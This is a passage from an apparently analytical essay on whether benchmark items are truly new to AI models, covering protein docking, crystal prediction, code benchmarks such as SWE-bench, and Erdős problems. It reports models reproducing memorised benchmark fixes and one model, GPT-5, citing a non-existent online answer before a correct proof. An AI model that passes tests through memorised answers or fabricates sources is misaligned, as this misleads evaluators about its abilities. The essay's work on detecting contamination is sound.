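The models usually found the right pocket, even for unfamiliar structures. By the 30–40 bin, test proteins already shared, on average, more than 60% of their sequence with the closest training protein. The models mostly failed on new poses in familiar pockets. In one example, all four models built part of a ligand as its mirror image, although the input specified the correct form. They may have copied the incorrect form from a similar group in the closest training structure.

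Because the team knew the training data, they could also measure how well pure copying would do. They took the closest training structure, built a model of the test protein from it, and placed the new ligand with the atoms it shared with the old ligand in their original positions. Then they made small adjustments to remove clashes. For high-similarity structures, this crude method came quite close to AlphaFold 3 when judged by ligand position alone, but fell further behind when distances to the protein also counted. The comparison favors copying, since the team used the answer to pick the best training structure and kept the best of 25 attempts for both methods. Even so, a high score on familiar structures evidently requires little more than copying a training structure and making small adjustments. An evaluator can't run this check on a chess model whose training data is secret.

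### Whether unfamiliar structures are also harder

The decline might have another cause. Perhaps structures with few relatives in the PDB are rare because they are difficult, with flexible ligands or shallow pockets, and any method would do poorly on them.

To test this, Škrinjar and colleagues used Glide, a conventional docking program that places a ligand by estimating physical forces. They gave it the true shape of the protein with the ligand removed, and the location of the pocket. Glide's success rate was about the same at every level of similarity, so the low-similarity structures are no harder to dock by estimating physical forces.

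That rules out only part of the explanation, because Glide received the protein's exact shape, while a co-folding model has to predict it. Proteins often change shape to accommodate a ligand, and the changes may be larger or stranger in unfamiliar cases. When the team gave Glide the protein shapes that AlphaFold 3 had predicted, the decline returned and persisted even when Glide also received the correct pocket location, so the main obstacle was the pocket's shape. The models may get that shape wrong because their training data contained nothing similar, or because those pockets are hard to predict whatever the training data contains. Redocking can't distinguish between these explanations.

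An evaluator can't take a wrong answer as evidence that a structure was new to the model. Morehead, Giri and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, tested co-folding models on 122 structures with unusual pockets, all deposited in the PDB by 2019. AlphaFold 3 may well have trained on these structures, yet it failed to find an accurate and chemically valid pose for more than 75% of them. Morehead and colleagues suggest that the models have overfitted to the most common kinds of pocket.

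### How reliable the lowest scores are

Coverage for this comparison is unusually high, at least for experimental structures, but the search can still miss relatives that are in the database. Škrinjar and colleagues caution that their alignments may fail in edge cases, which would give a test structure too low a score. The lowest bin has only 76 structures, so a few such failures could distort it. If the search missed the close relatives of 1% of the roughly 2,000 structures that belong in higher bins, and put those structures in the lowest bin, about 20 of the 76 would be there by mistake. They would probably be easier than the rest and would inflate the success rate. Real failures should distort the rate less, because most test structures have several relatives and the search would have to miss all of them.

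Test data can also leak, less obviously, when developers use it to choose a final model. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, points out that the developers of AlphaFold 3 selected among versions of the model using structures released between 30 September 2021 and 13 January 2023. Some of those structures may be in Runs N' Poses. The model never trained on them, so they are not contamination in the strict sense, but the developers may have picked the version that happened to do best on them. The reviewers asked for a subset of the benchmark without those structures.

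### Newer models and synthetic structures

By September 2026, openly available models had made little progress on the least similar structures. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compares several models on 90 ligands with a similarity below 20, using each model's most confident prediction. The paper adds its own method, SoupFold, to existing models.

| Model | Successes out of 90 | Success rate |
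|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 26 | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 25 | 27.8% |
| ESMFold2 with SoupFold | 26 | 28.9% |
| Protenix | 19 | 21.1% |
| Protenix with SoupFold | 23 | 25.6% |
| OpenDDE | 14 | 15.6% |
| OpenDDE with SoupFold | 22 | 24.4% |

With only 90 ligands, the 95% confidence interval for AlphaFold 3 runs from about 21% to 39%, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

Two companies have reported larger gains with models they have not released. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that Genesis Molecular AI's model of the same name produced an accurate and physically valid pose for 85.2% of the Runs N' Poses structures released after 1 June 2023, against 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. Both figures count the best of five attempts. Pearl also generally led in the lowest similarity bins, but its accuracy still dropped significantly on unfamiliar pockets and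 ligands, as Walters observes in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*.

Pearl's training data complicates the comparison with the PDB because it includes synthetic structures as well as real ones. Its developers made the synthetic structures by using physics-based methods to place computer-generated ligands in known proteins. In an experiment with a smaller version of Pearl, they used 582,065 synthetic structures of 910 proteins, an average of 640 ligands per protein, and accuracy rose as they added more. The full model trained on a larger set, which the company has not released.

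Pearl's developers made the synthetic structures only from public entries up to the 2021 cutoff, so the date cutoff is still valid. But the similarity scores are unreliable for Pearl because Škrinjar and colleagues calculated them against the PDB alone. For example, a test structure's closest relative in the PDB could score 15, while one of the 640 ligands that Pearl's developers placed in the same protein could sit in the same pocket in much the same pose as the test ligand and score 60. The PDB covers nearly all the relevant protein-ligand complexes for AlphaFold 3, but it may cover only a small share for Pearl.

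Such a synthetic structure isn't a leaked answer, since its makers never saw the experimental result, and it is only as accurate as the physics that produced it. A drug designer may not care whether Pearl gets a pose right by recalling a computed example or by working it out afresh, but anyone measuring how well Pearl generalises needs to know. They would have to recalculate the similarity scores with the synthetic structures included. Dobles and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data reduced memorisation without eliminating it.

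The other company model is IsoDDE, a drug design engine. *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) reports that IsoDDE's accuracy on the least similar structures in Runs N' Poses was 50%, compared with 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. If the sample was about as large as the 90 ligands above, that difference is too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

Less is known about IsoDDE's training data. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the developer's director of machine learning says the company's data strategy combines public data, synthetic data and sources it will try to license. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, says in the same article that outsiders can't tell how much any private structures contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that they were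 essential, because his own team is seeing gains from public data. Either way, low similarity to the PDB is much weaker evidence that a structure is new to IsoDDE than that it is new to AlphaFold 3. Pharmaceutical companies own thousands of unpublished structures, many of them of proteins that also interest their competitors.

Unpublished structures can also serve as test items. Dobles and colleagues tested Pearl on 111 structures from their company's drug programmes, none of which they had used in training. With five attempts, Pearl placed the ligand within 2 Å in 66.1% of cases, compared with 85.9% on Runs N' Poses. The best comparable open model reached 39.4%. Nobody outside the company can check how similar the 111 structures are to public ones, but the lower scores fit the view that public benchmarks consist mostly of near matches.

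A third source of new items is the OpenBind project, which Walters says aims to produce 500,000 X-ray structures in five years. Genesis Molecular AI's *Zero-shot Pearl System Surpasses All Cofolding Models on OpenBind* (2026) describes OpenBind's first benchmark as 802 structures of one viral enzyme with different ligands. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports that the project released 717 new ligand-bound structures and its own model in August 2026. Hundreds of ligands in one enzyme are a good test of a model's sensitivity to small chemical changes, but they show little about how it handles unfamiliar pockets.

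General-purpose language models have recently begun to predict protein structures, but the PDB is much weaker evidence of whether a protein is new to them, because their developers do not say which biological data they used, and papers and web pages describe many proteins in words. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models rely on memory, and notes that recent ones appear to have trained on large amounts of biological data.

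### When a crystal is new only to the search

Inorganic crystals, such as metal oxides, also have large databases. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database collects measured structures, and the Materials Project holds hundreds of thousands of calculated ones. In two prominent cases, researchers announced new materials that other chemists then identified as known. The databases held the relevant entries, but a strict match rule could not link them to the announced materials.

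A crystal is a small block of atoms, the *unit cell*, repeated in every direction. In an *ordered* crystal, each position in the cell always holds the same element. In a *disordered* crystal, two or more elements share a position. Each copy of the cell has one of them there, more or less at random, and only the overall proportions are fixed. A database of measured structures might record that tantalum occupies a position in one third of the cells and chromium in the other two thirds.

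Standard calculations of a crystal's energy can't represent a fraction of an atom, so they require a definite element in every position. Databases of calculated structures, and the model training sets drawn from them, therefore consist almost entirely of ordered crystals. To represent a disordered material, a researcher has to choose one arrangement of its atoms.

The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the size of the cell. Six metal positions, two for tantalum and four for chromium, can be filled in 15 ways. In the same proportions, 12 positions can be filled in 495 ways and 24 in 735,471, although many of these are the same arrangement rotated or shifted. A rule that compares atoms position by position will treat each distinct arrangement as a different material, and all of them as different from the disordered crystal, so a prediction program can count thousands of versions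 of one well-known substance as new compounds.

Chemists usually make oxides by heating powders to high temperatures, which favours random mixing, so an attempt to make the predicted ordered compound may produce the familiar disordered one. X-ray measurements can usually distinguish the two, because an ordered arrangement has a longer repeating pattern, which produces extra peaks. These peaks can be faint, however, and software set up to fit an ordered structure may accept a fit even when they are missing.

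The first case is the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that plans syntheses, mixes and heats powders, and interprets the X-ray results. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable.

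*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. It found that the automated analysis of the X-ray data was unreliable, so in some cases the evidence did not show that the laboratory had made the intended compound. It also found that the predictions ignored disorder by placing the elements of every compound in separate positions. In reality, elements can share positions, and the product was very often a known alloy or mixed oxide.

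The A-Lab dispute was about whether materials were new to science, while the second case also involves a model's training data. MatterGen is a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) validated it by requesting materials with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They had one of the suggested materials made, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and measured its bulk modulus as 169 gigapascals. They reported that the tantalum and chromium in the sample were disordered.

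Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, identified the sample as a compound first reported in 1972, with the formula Ta½Cr½O₂, and noted that it was in MatterGen's training set. The two formulas have different ratios of tantalum to chromium. Disordered materials can often exist over a range of ratios, so a search that starts by comparing formulas may discard the right entry before comparing structures.

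If Juelsholt is right, the measurement shows that MatterGen proposed a material with roughly the requested stiffness, but not that it can do so for a material outside its training data. Doing that is harder, and is the main reason to use a generative model instead of searching a list.

The known compound was in MatterGen's training set, so coverage, in the terms of the miss-rate formula, was not the problem. Better search software would not have helped either if it applied the same strict rule. An evaluator needs a rule that ignores which of two interchangeable elements sits in which position. The simplest version gives both elements the same label, reduces each crystal to its smallest repeating cell, and compares the results. Zeni and colleagues had developed a more careful version, which checks whether two ordered structures could be versions of the same disordered one. Any such rule also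 has to specify how far the proportions may differ.

A looser rule that ignores order can count two different materials as one. Copper and gold in a ratio of three to one can form either a random mixture or an ordered crystal, and the ordered form conducts electricity better. Treating them as the same material is the safer error when the claim is that a model has never seen anything like its output. A chemist who claims to have made a new ordered compound can show that it differs from the disordered form by its extra X-ray peaks.

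## Programming tasks searched for in public code archives

Source code has the largest public record of the five fields, but a search of it depends on the match rule even more than a search for crystals does. Two programs can do the same job with hardly a line in common, and a one-character change can make a program do the opposite. The evaluator also has to decide what to search for, because a task's description, starting code and solution are often stored in different places.

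### What the records hold

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, copies public *repositories* (project folders with their history of changes) from GitHub and other hosts. It reported holding 421 million projects in January 2026 (Software Heritage, 2026) and 28 billion source files in March 2026 (Software Heritage, 2026).

The archive identifies each file by a *hash*, a short code that depends only on the file's content. Under the specification, SWHID's *Core identifiers*, a computer applies the SHA-1 hash function to the word "blob", a space, the file's length in bytes, a null byte and then the content. Take this function, which checks that a list has no repeated items:

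```python
def all_different(items):
    return len(items) == len(set(items))
```

As a file, it is 67 bytes long. Every file with the same 67 bytes gets the same hash, whatever its name. But some Windows editors end each line with two characters instead of one, which makes the file 69 bytes long and gives it an unrelated hash.

A hash lookup shows only whether the archive holds this exact file. If the lookup finds no match, the function could still be in thousands of files alongside other code. An evaluator has to download the files to search inside them, because the datasets that Software Heritage publishes for large-scale analysis leave out file contents.

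GitHub's own code search looks inside files, but it covers only the default branch (the main version) of each repository. It also excludes generated code and files over 350 KiB, and GitHub warns that it does not support exhaustive search. A forum post, *GitHub code search skips 9 CPython source files because they are large*, describes a search for a function definition in the source code of Python itself. The search returned no result because the definition was in a file above the size limit.

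The third record, The Stack v2, is a public training set built from Software Heritage. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 7.5 million Python repositories and 8.0 million Java repositories, with a cutoff of September 2023. If a model was trained on The Stack v2, the record covers all of that part of its training data. For a model whose training data is secret, the record shows only what another developer collecting public code would probably have picked up.

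### Four match rules for one function

Each rule below detects the copy that the rule above it misses. In every row except the first and last, the copier has renamed the function and called its argument `xs`, and the table shows only the line that computes the result.

| Match rule | A copy it catches | A copy it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identical file | The same file under another name | The same file with a blank line added |
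| Identical after renaming and reformatting | `return len(xs)==len(set(xs))` | `return len(xs) == (len(set(xs)))` |
| Same syntax tree | `return len(xs) == (len(set(xs)))` | `return len(set(xs)) == len(xs)` |
| Same behaviour | `return len(set(xs)) == len(xs)` | The original function, with every line turned into a comment |

The second rule replaces names the programmer chose with standard ones and makes spacing and line breaks uniform. It should leave built-in names such as `len` and `set` alone. If it replaced those too, the function would match `str(n) == str(abs(n))`, which checks that a whole number isn't negative.

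A *syntax tree* is a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. Python's own parser drops unnecessary brackets when it builds the tree, so the extra pair in the table doesn't change it. Swapping the two sides of the comparison produces a different tree because the branches are in a different order.

An evaluator can compare behaviour by running both functions on many inputs and checking whether the outputs agree. This also catches versions that share almost no text with the original, such as one that goes through the list one item at a time and stops at the first repeat. But no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike, and much archived code won't run without other files.

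The comment in the last row does nothing when run, so the behaviour rule misses it, but a language model can learn from it as easily as from working code. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found a real example in a training set, a benchmark solution with nearly every line commented out. It scored 91 out of 100 for text similarity and 0 for syntax tree similarity. They also found the opposite error, in which a function that counts the numbers that are zero or more got a perfect syntax tree score against one that counts the numbers that are zero or less.

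### Three answers for the same exercises

Riddell and colleagues searched two public training sets for the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises from 2021 on which developers reported scores for years. The training sets were the GitHub part of The Pile and the Python part of The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2.

For each exercise, the researchers took the benchmark's own solution and slid a window of the same length along the training code, one character at a time. They scored the text in each window by how many edits would turn it into the solution, and kept the 500 closest matches. Dolos, a program that detects plagiarism in students' code, then compared the syntax trees of those matches with the solution's. They limited Dolos to these matches because running it on all the training code would have taken an estimated 520,000 processor hours for MBPP alone.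 They counted a solution as seen if either the edit score or the Dolos score was 100, the maximum.

| Benchmark | Solutions seen in The Pile | Solutions seen in The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 exercises) | 20 (12.2%) | 31 (18.9%) |
| MBPP (500 test exercises) | 18 (3.6%) | 104 (20.8%) |

The Stack already excluded exact text matches with both benchmarks, so these are mostly copies that exact matching missed. The copies seem to have helped the largest StarCoderBase model, which was trained on The Stack and solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP exercises and 33.8% of the rest. Difficulty does not explain the gap, because a model trained on The Pile solved only 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all the exercises.

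A match did not guarantee a correct answer, however. One MBPP exercise asks for the closest number smaller than *n*, and its solution returns *n* − 1. StarCoderBase got this exercise wrong even though its training data contained at least ten similar programs. Code that subtracts one is common but rarely appears with that question.

Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, also searched StarCoder's training data from The Stack for items from 83 benchmarks. They found only 3 of HumanEval's 164 exercises (1.8%) and 4 of MBPP's 974 (0.4%). Software flagged pairs of similar items, and at least two of eight experienced programmers checked each pair. The reviewers agreed almost perfectly, so the low figures are unlikely to come from careless checking.

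The more likely cause is the unit of comparison. The software compared each benchmark item with a whole training file. Its score was the number of different two-token sequences the two shared, divided by the number that occurred in either, and it flagged pairs that scored above 0.7. If a file contains an entire solution but the solution supplies only a tenth of the file's sequences, the score is 0.1. This search can therefore find a copied solution only if it makes up most of its file. The search did find all 40 of the small buggy programs in QuixBugs, in a copy of the benchmark's repository.

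If the 31 HumanEval matches found by Riddell and colleagues are all correct, the search by Zhou and colleagues missed about 90% of them. By the formula for the remaining probability, finding no match for a HumanEval solution would then lower the chance that it was in the data only from 19% to 17%. Some of the 31 matches are probably false, but even if half are, the miss rate is still about 80%.

*MHPP* (2024) used another detector and flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test set. An evaluator could thus report contamination of 0.4%, 20.8% or 65.4% for the same benchmark, depending on the tool and the data it searched. The choice can also affect comparisons between models. Riddell and colleagues found that removing contaminated exercises did not change how their models ranked, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that rankings differed between contaminated and uncontaminated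 tests.

### SWE-bench and the fixes already in the code

SWE-bench replaced short exercises with real repairs. Each task gives a model a bug report from GitHub and the repository as it was before the repair, and hidden tests check the model's changes. SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers in 2024, became the standard measure of coding ability.

The repository is almost certainly in any code archive, so the search has to check whether the repair is there too. Model developers usually train on a later copy of the repository, which contains the repaired lines among many other changes. A search for the repaired file's hash will succeed only if somebody copied the repository after the repair and before the next edit to that file.

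Wu and colleagues checked The Stack v2 by hand and found the repairs for 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Zhou and colleagues had found only 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) in the older Stack. The older data explains some of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues must also have missed many repairs because they compared whole items with whole files.

Wu and colleagues also built a tool, BenchChecker, for models with secret training data. It first tests whether the model trained on the repository, by giving the model the beginnings of distinctive snippets and counting how often it supplies the next word. It then checks whether the repair was still in the repository at the model's cutoff date. With similarity matching, this second check found 98% of the repairs that were present, but it found only 65% when the text had to be identical.

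They report results for the whole tool on three models "trained on The Stack v2". Only StarCoder2 provides a sound test, because Zhou and colleagues date the other two, StarCoder and CodeGen2, to May 2023, four months before The Stack v2's cutoff. On StarCoder2, BenchChecker detected 97.9% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the others.

On the public leaderboard, BenchChecker flagged 326 of the 500 tasks for most of the top ten entries. The leading entry scored 78.8% on all 500 tasks and 74.7% on the remaining 174. Wu and colleagues stress the larger drop on tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours. The same entry solved 19 of all 42 such tasks, but 9 of the 25 that remained. At its original rate it would have solved about 11 of those 25, so the drop is about two tasks.

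The 174 tasks also can't be assumed to be absent from the model's training data. BenchChecker left many of them unflagged because someone had removed or rewritten the repair before the model's cutoff. Training data that included older copies of the code, or the project's history of changes, would still have contained the repair.

### What developers have said about SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns per task trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced a repair or exact details of a task description for at least some tasks.

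The published examples vary in strength as evidence that a model had seen the fix. Gemini was given only a task's identifier and reproduced a fix to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that the program shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It wrote the two lines of the real fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention, but put them slightly too early in the function. Claude correctly quoted a comment and four lines of code, but the fix had deleted those lines, so Claude may have remembered the original repository, which every model receives as part of the task.

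A search for the repaired code could find nothing even if the training data contained the one fact a model needed. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software, and OpenAI traces that information to the release notes.

Anthropic still reported SWE-bench scores when it released Claude Opus 4.7, but according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), it screened three versions of the benchmark for signs of memorisation and left out the tasks it flagged. For its own benchmark, *SWE Atlas* compared models' successful solutions with the original programmers' code. The similarity was low, at 0.10 and 0.16 on two measures for Opus 4.7. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against memory in general, because a model can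 remember how a repair works and write it differently, as Wu and colleagues point out.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity helps a model. They rewrote each bug report, replaced the repository's names, reordered its functions and rephrased the code near the bug, all without changing what the program did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points on 300 tasks that Chen and colleagues had picked for showing the strongest signs of leakage.

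Most of the drop in tasks solved came from the new names, which suggests that an exact copy in the training data helps a model more than a renamed one. But the new names also described the code less well. `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite`, which would slow down a programmer who had never seen the original. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the changes. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily have hidden.

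### Code that no archive has

As of early 2025, Software Heritage was one to two years behind in collecting new repositories and updates, though it planned to cut the delay to days or weeks. Until it does, searches for recent tasks are the most likely to miss code that is already public. An evaluator can check for this gap by looking up other files that the same project published in the same week.

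Some code will never enter the Software Heritage archive. If a programmer deleted a repository before Software Heritage began copying from that host, the archive doesn't have it, but an AI developer who copied the host earlier might. Software Heritage also removes some material under its content policy, skips objects over 100 MB and sometimes fails to load very large repositories, such as those of Linux and Chromium.

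Public code archives don't include private repositories. An AI developer can train on its own internal code, or buy access to someone else's, and a search of public archives won't find that code. Software Heritage tells programmers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that making a repository private is the only way to be sure no language model trains on it, but this doesn't prevent the company that owns the repository from training on it.

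Solutions also appear in places that a code archive doesn't cover, such as forum posts and tutorials. Zacchiroli (2023) listed wikis, bug reports and code reviews among the material Software Heritage did not yet collect. Bug reports matter most for SWE-bench, because people often suggest a fix while discussing the bug. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check in which 32.67% of successful solutions had the answer in the report or its comments. An evaluator who searched only the code would miss those discussions.

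Code written by models may be the largest gap in public archives. A developer can have a model write thousands of exercises with solutions, run them to discard the wrong ones, train on the rest and publish nothing. Some of those exercises will closely resemble a benchmark's tasks, even if no one intended it. If the developer published them, only a matching rule that compares how programs behave would reliably connect them to the benchmark, because two models rarely write the same solution in the same words.

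### Tasks that are meant to be new

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects problems from programming contests and records when each one came out, so an evaluator can use only those newer than a model. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench do the same for bug reports. Zhou and colleagues found none of LiveCodeBench's 511 code-writing problems in StarCoder's training data, but their search missed so much that this result is weak evidence by itself. The dates are much better evidence, because The Stack's data ends in 2022 and the benchmark started collecting problems in 2023.

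However, new repositories often contain old code. Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on popular repositories created after The Stack v2's cutoff, so it should have flagged none of them. In one comparison, it flagged nearly 30% of the Java repositories for StarCoder2. Across their tests, 90.3% of these false positives came from code reused from older projects. One new repository contained the skeleton of an existing business application, including its rare variable names.

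A model may score lower on newer tasks because they are harder, so a lower score doesn't show that it had memorized the older ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of the 110 newer tasks. After Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, it still solved 35.6%, about twice its score on the newer tasks. Unless the model could still recall most of what it had memorized, much of the gap must come from the newer tasks being harder.

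*SWE-PRBench* (2026), which tests models on reviewing code changes, combines a date limit with guesses about which code AI developers leave out of training data. It takes changes from a six-month window, favours less popular repositories and oversamples code under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes modified versions to share their source. Oversampling GPL code would have worked for StarCoder, which was trained on The Stack, a dataset containing only code under more permissive licences. It may not work for a model whose developer ignores licences, and some risk remains, according to the benchmark's documentation.

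SWE-bench Pro draws on both public and private repositories. OpenAI recommended its public part in February 2026, after finding that contamination was rarer there and that no model could reproduce a complete repair. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, reported that the best pass rate on the public part's 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

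Most of the broken tasks in the audit had tests that rejected correct work, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading, while a minority had tests that were too lenient. The tasks in the first group made up about 23% of the benchmark by OpenAI's more cautious count. A model that solved every other task would score about 77%, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed some tests whose requirements it could not legitimately have known. It may have guessed those requirements, or it may have remembered them from its training data, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`.

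Keeping repositories private should prevent contamination from public sources, but testing a commercial model usually requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers. The protection then depends on the developer not training on the tasks.

OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That would avoid pairing descriptions with tests that were never meant to fit them. Whether the solutions are also new depends on their length. The HumanEval exercises were also written by hand, and were published in 2021. Riddell and colleagues nevertheless searched The Pile, which dates from 2020, and found perfect-scoring matches for 20 of the 164 HumanEval solutions. Because The Pile is older, these matches can't be leaks from the benchmark. Apart from any false matches, other programmers had already written the same few lines, as is bound to happen when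 a task has only one or two natural solutions. A repair that runs to hundreds of lines across several files is far less likely to match existing code by chance.

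## Mathematical problems checked against the literature

Mathematicians publish most of what they prove, and theorems don't go out of date, so the mathematical literature is a nearly complete record of solved problems. In the miss-rate formula, this means coverage is high. Recall is poor, however, because the literature is much harder to search than a chess database. To decide whether a 1961 paper answers a question posed in different words, a person has to read the paper and often supply a missing step.

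The problems of Paul Erdős give some idea of how unreliable an empty literature search can be. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects them and labels each one open or solved. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. In late 2025, two teams used AI to recheck hundreds of the "open" labels.

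### Answers that earlier searches missed

Problem 515 concerns *entire functions*, which have a power series that converges everywhere. Erdős asked whether every such function f that isn't a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^−λ is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper had settled the question without mentioning Erdős or his problem. It was about integrals of e^−F for *subharmonic* functions F, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. The function log |f| is subharmonic, and if F = λ log |f|, then e^−F = |f|^−λ. Someone still had to check the paper's definition of "subharmonic", because log |f| drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero and the theorem applies only if the definition allows this.

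Part of problem 750 asks for a graph (a network of points and links) that needs infinitely many colours if linked points must differ in colour, yet in which any m points include at least (1/2 − ε)m with no links among them. A 1982 paper constructs graphs in which any m points include (1 − ε)m that split into two groups, with no links inside either group. The larger group has at least (1/2 − ε/2)m points, which is more than the problem requires. GPT-5 found the paper and added this missing one-line step without being asked.

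Problem 1043 is about the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether the region's shadow on some straight line must have length 2 or less. Pommerenke showed that it need not, in a remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. The paper's entry in MathSciNet, a standard database of reviews, does not mention the remark, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

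*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives some stranger examples. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realising it. An example that Marshall Hall gave in 1947 disproves the conjecture in problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. Problem 397 is almost the same as a question in the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

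### How often "open" was wrong

At the end of October 2025, Bloom's site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Bubeck and colleagues had given GPT-5 a link to or a screenshot of every open problem and told it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. With its help they found published solutions to 10 problems, about 1.5% of the open ones, and noteworthy partial results on another 10.

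In December, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 problems then labelled open. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended. The remaining 13 correctly answered the intended question.

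| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found the first known solution | 2 |
| Found the first known solution to one part of a problem | 3 |
| Found its own solution, which others had already published | 3 |
| Located a published solution | 5 |

Eight of the 700 problems, or 1.1%, had solutions in the literature. This figure and the 1.5% from October are minimums, because they count only the solutions that someone found. None of Aletheia's eight was among GPT-5's ten, although GPT-5 had presumably searched for solutions to most of those eight problems two months earlier. Feng and colleagues also didn't examine the answers to 488 problems that Aletheia's checker rejected, and some of those problems may have published solutions too.

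The five results that look new may already have been known. Feng and colleagues counted nine at one stage, but further searches and outside experts reduced the number. They call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and find it highly plausible that people discovered the remaining results years ago but didn't think them worth publishing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written in November, credits Aletheia with four open problems from the study.

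The figure of 13 out of 700 is not Aletheia's success rate at solving open problems. Five of the 13 were successful searches, three repeated known results, and three settled only part of a problem. The other two were complete solutions, but the one to problem 652 follows immediately from results already in the literature. The 700 are also a poor denominator because they include problems that were already solved, problems with faulty wording and problems that experts have failed to solve for decades.

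To judge whether a model solved a problem or remembered it, an evaluator needs to know how many of the problems it solved already had published solutions. Aletheia produced its own solutions to eight problems, and three of those solutions were already in print. That is 38%, far above the 1% for the whole list, though with only eight cases the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%. If, say, 5% of the 700 problems, or 35, had published solutions, then Aletheia solved 3 of those 35 for itself (9%) but only 5 of the other 665 (0.8%). It would then be about eleven times as likely to solve a problem that someone had already solved. Such problems are probably easier on average, and Aletheia may also have learned some of the solutions in training. Whatever the reason, a model's success is evidence that the "open" label was wrong, so an evaluator should search the literature again after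 a model solves a problem.

Faulty wording causes a different error. Bloom's site had copied problem 75 accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős's formulation was flawed, so Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written rather than the one he intended. A literature search will usually find nothing on such a problem. That result is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the intended problem is new.

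These difficulties also affect larger tallies. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists papers that claim AI-assisted solutions to open problems, many of them from Bloom's site, but does not treat the list as a definitive count of problems that AI has solved.

### Repeating a proof without naming its source

Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, had wondered for years how many parity checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. The code's words are sets of links among n points, and none of them may be a *clique*, a set of links that joins every pair in some group of points. A random construction shows that about n checks are enough. When the two researchers asked GPT-5 whether fewer would do, it first responded that n were necessary and cited an online answer that didn't exist. After they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof that at least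 n/2 are needed. They then found a construction that achieves this minimum.

The researchers soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result as GPT-5, with the same proof, almost three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. Asking a model for sources in a separate session is therefore an easy extra search that can find material from the model's training data as well as what is online.

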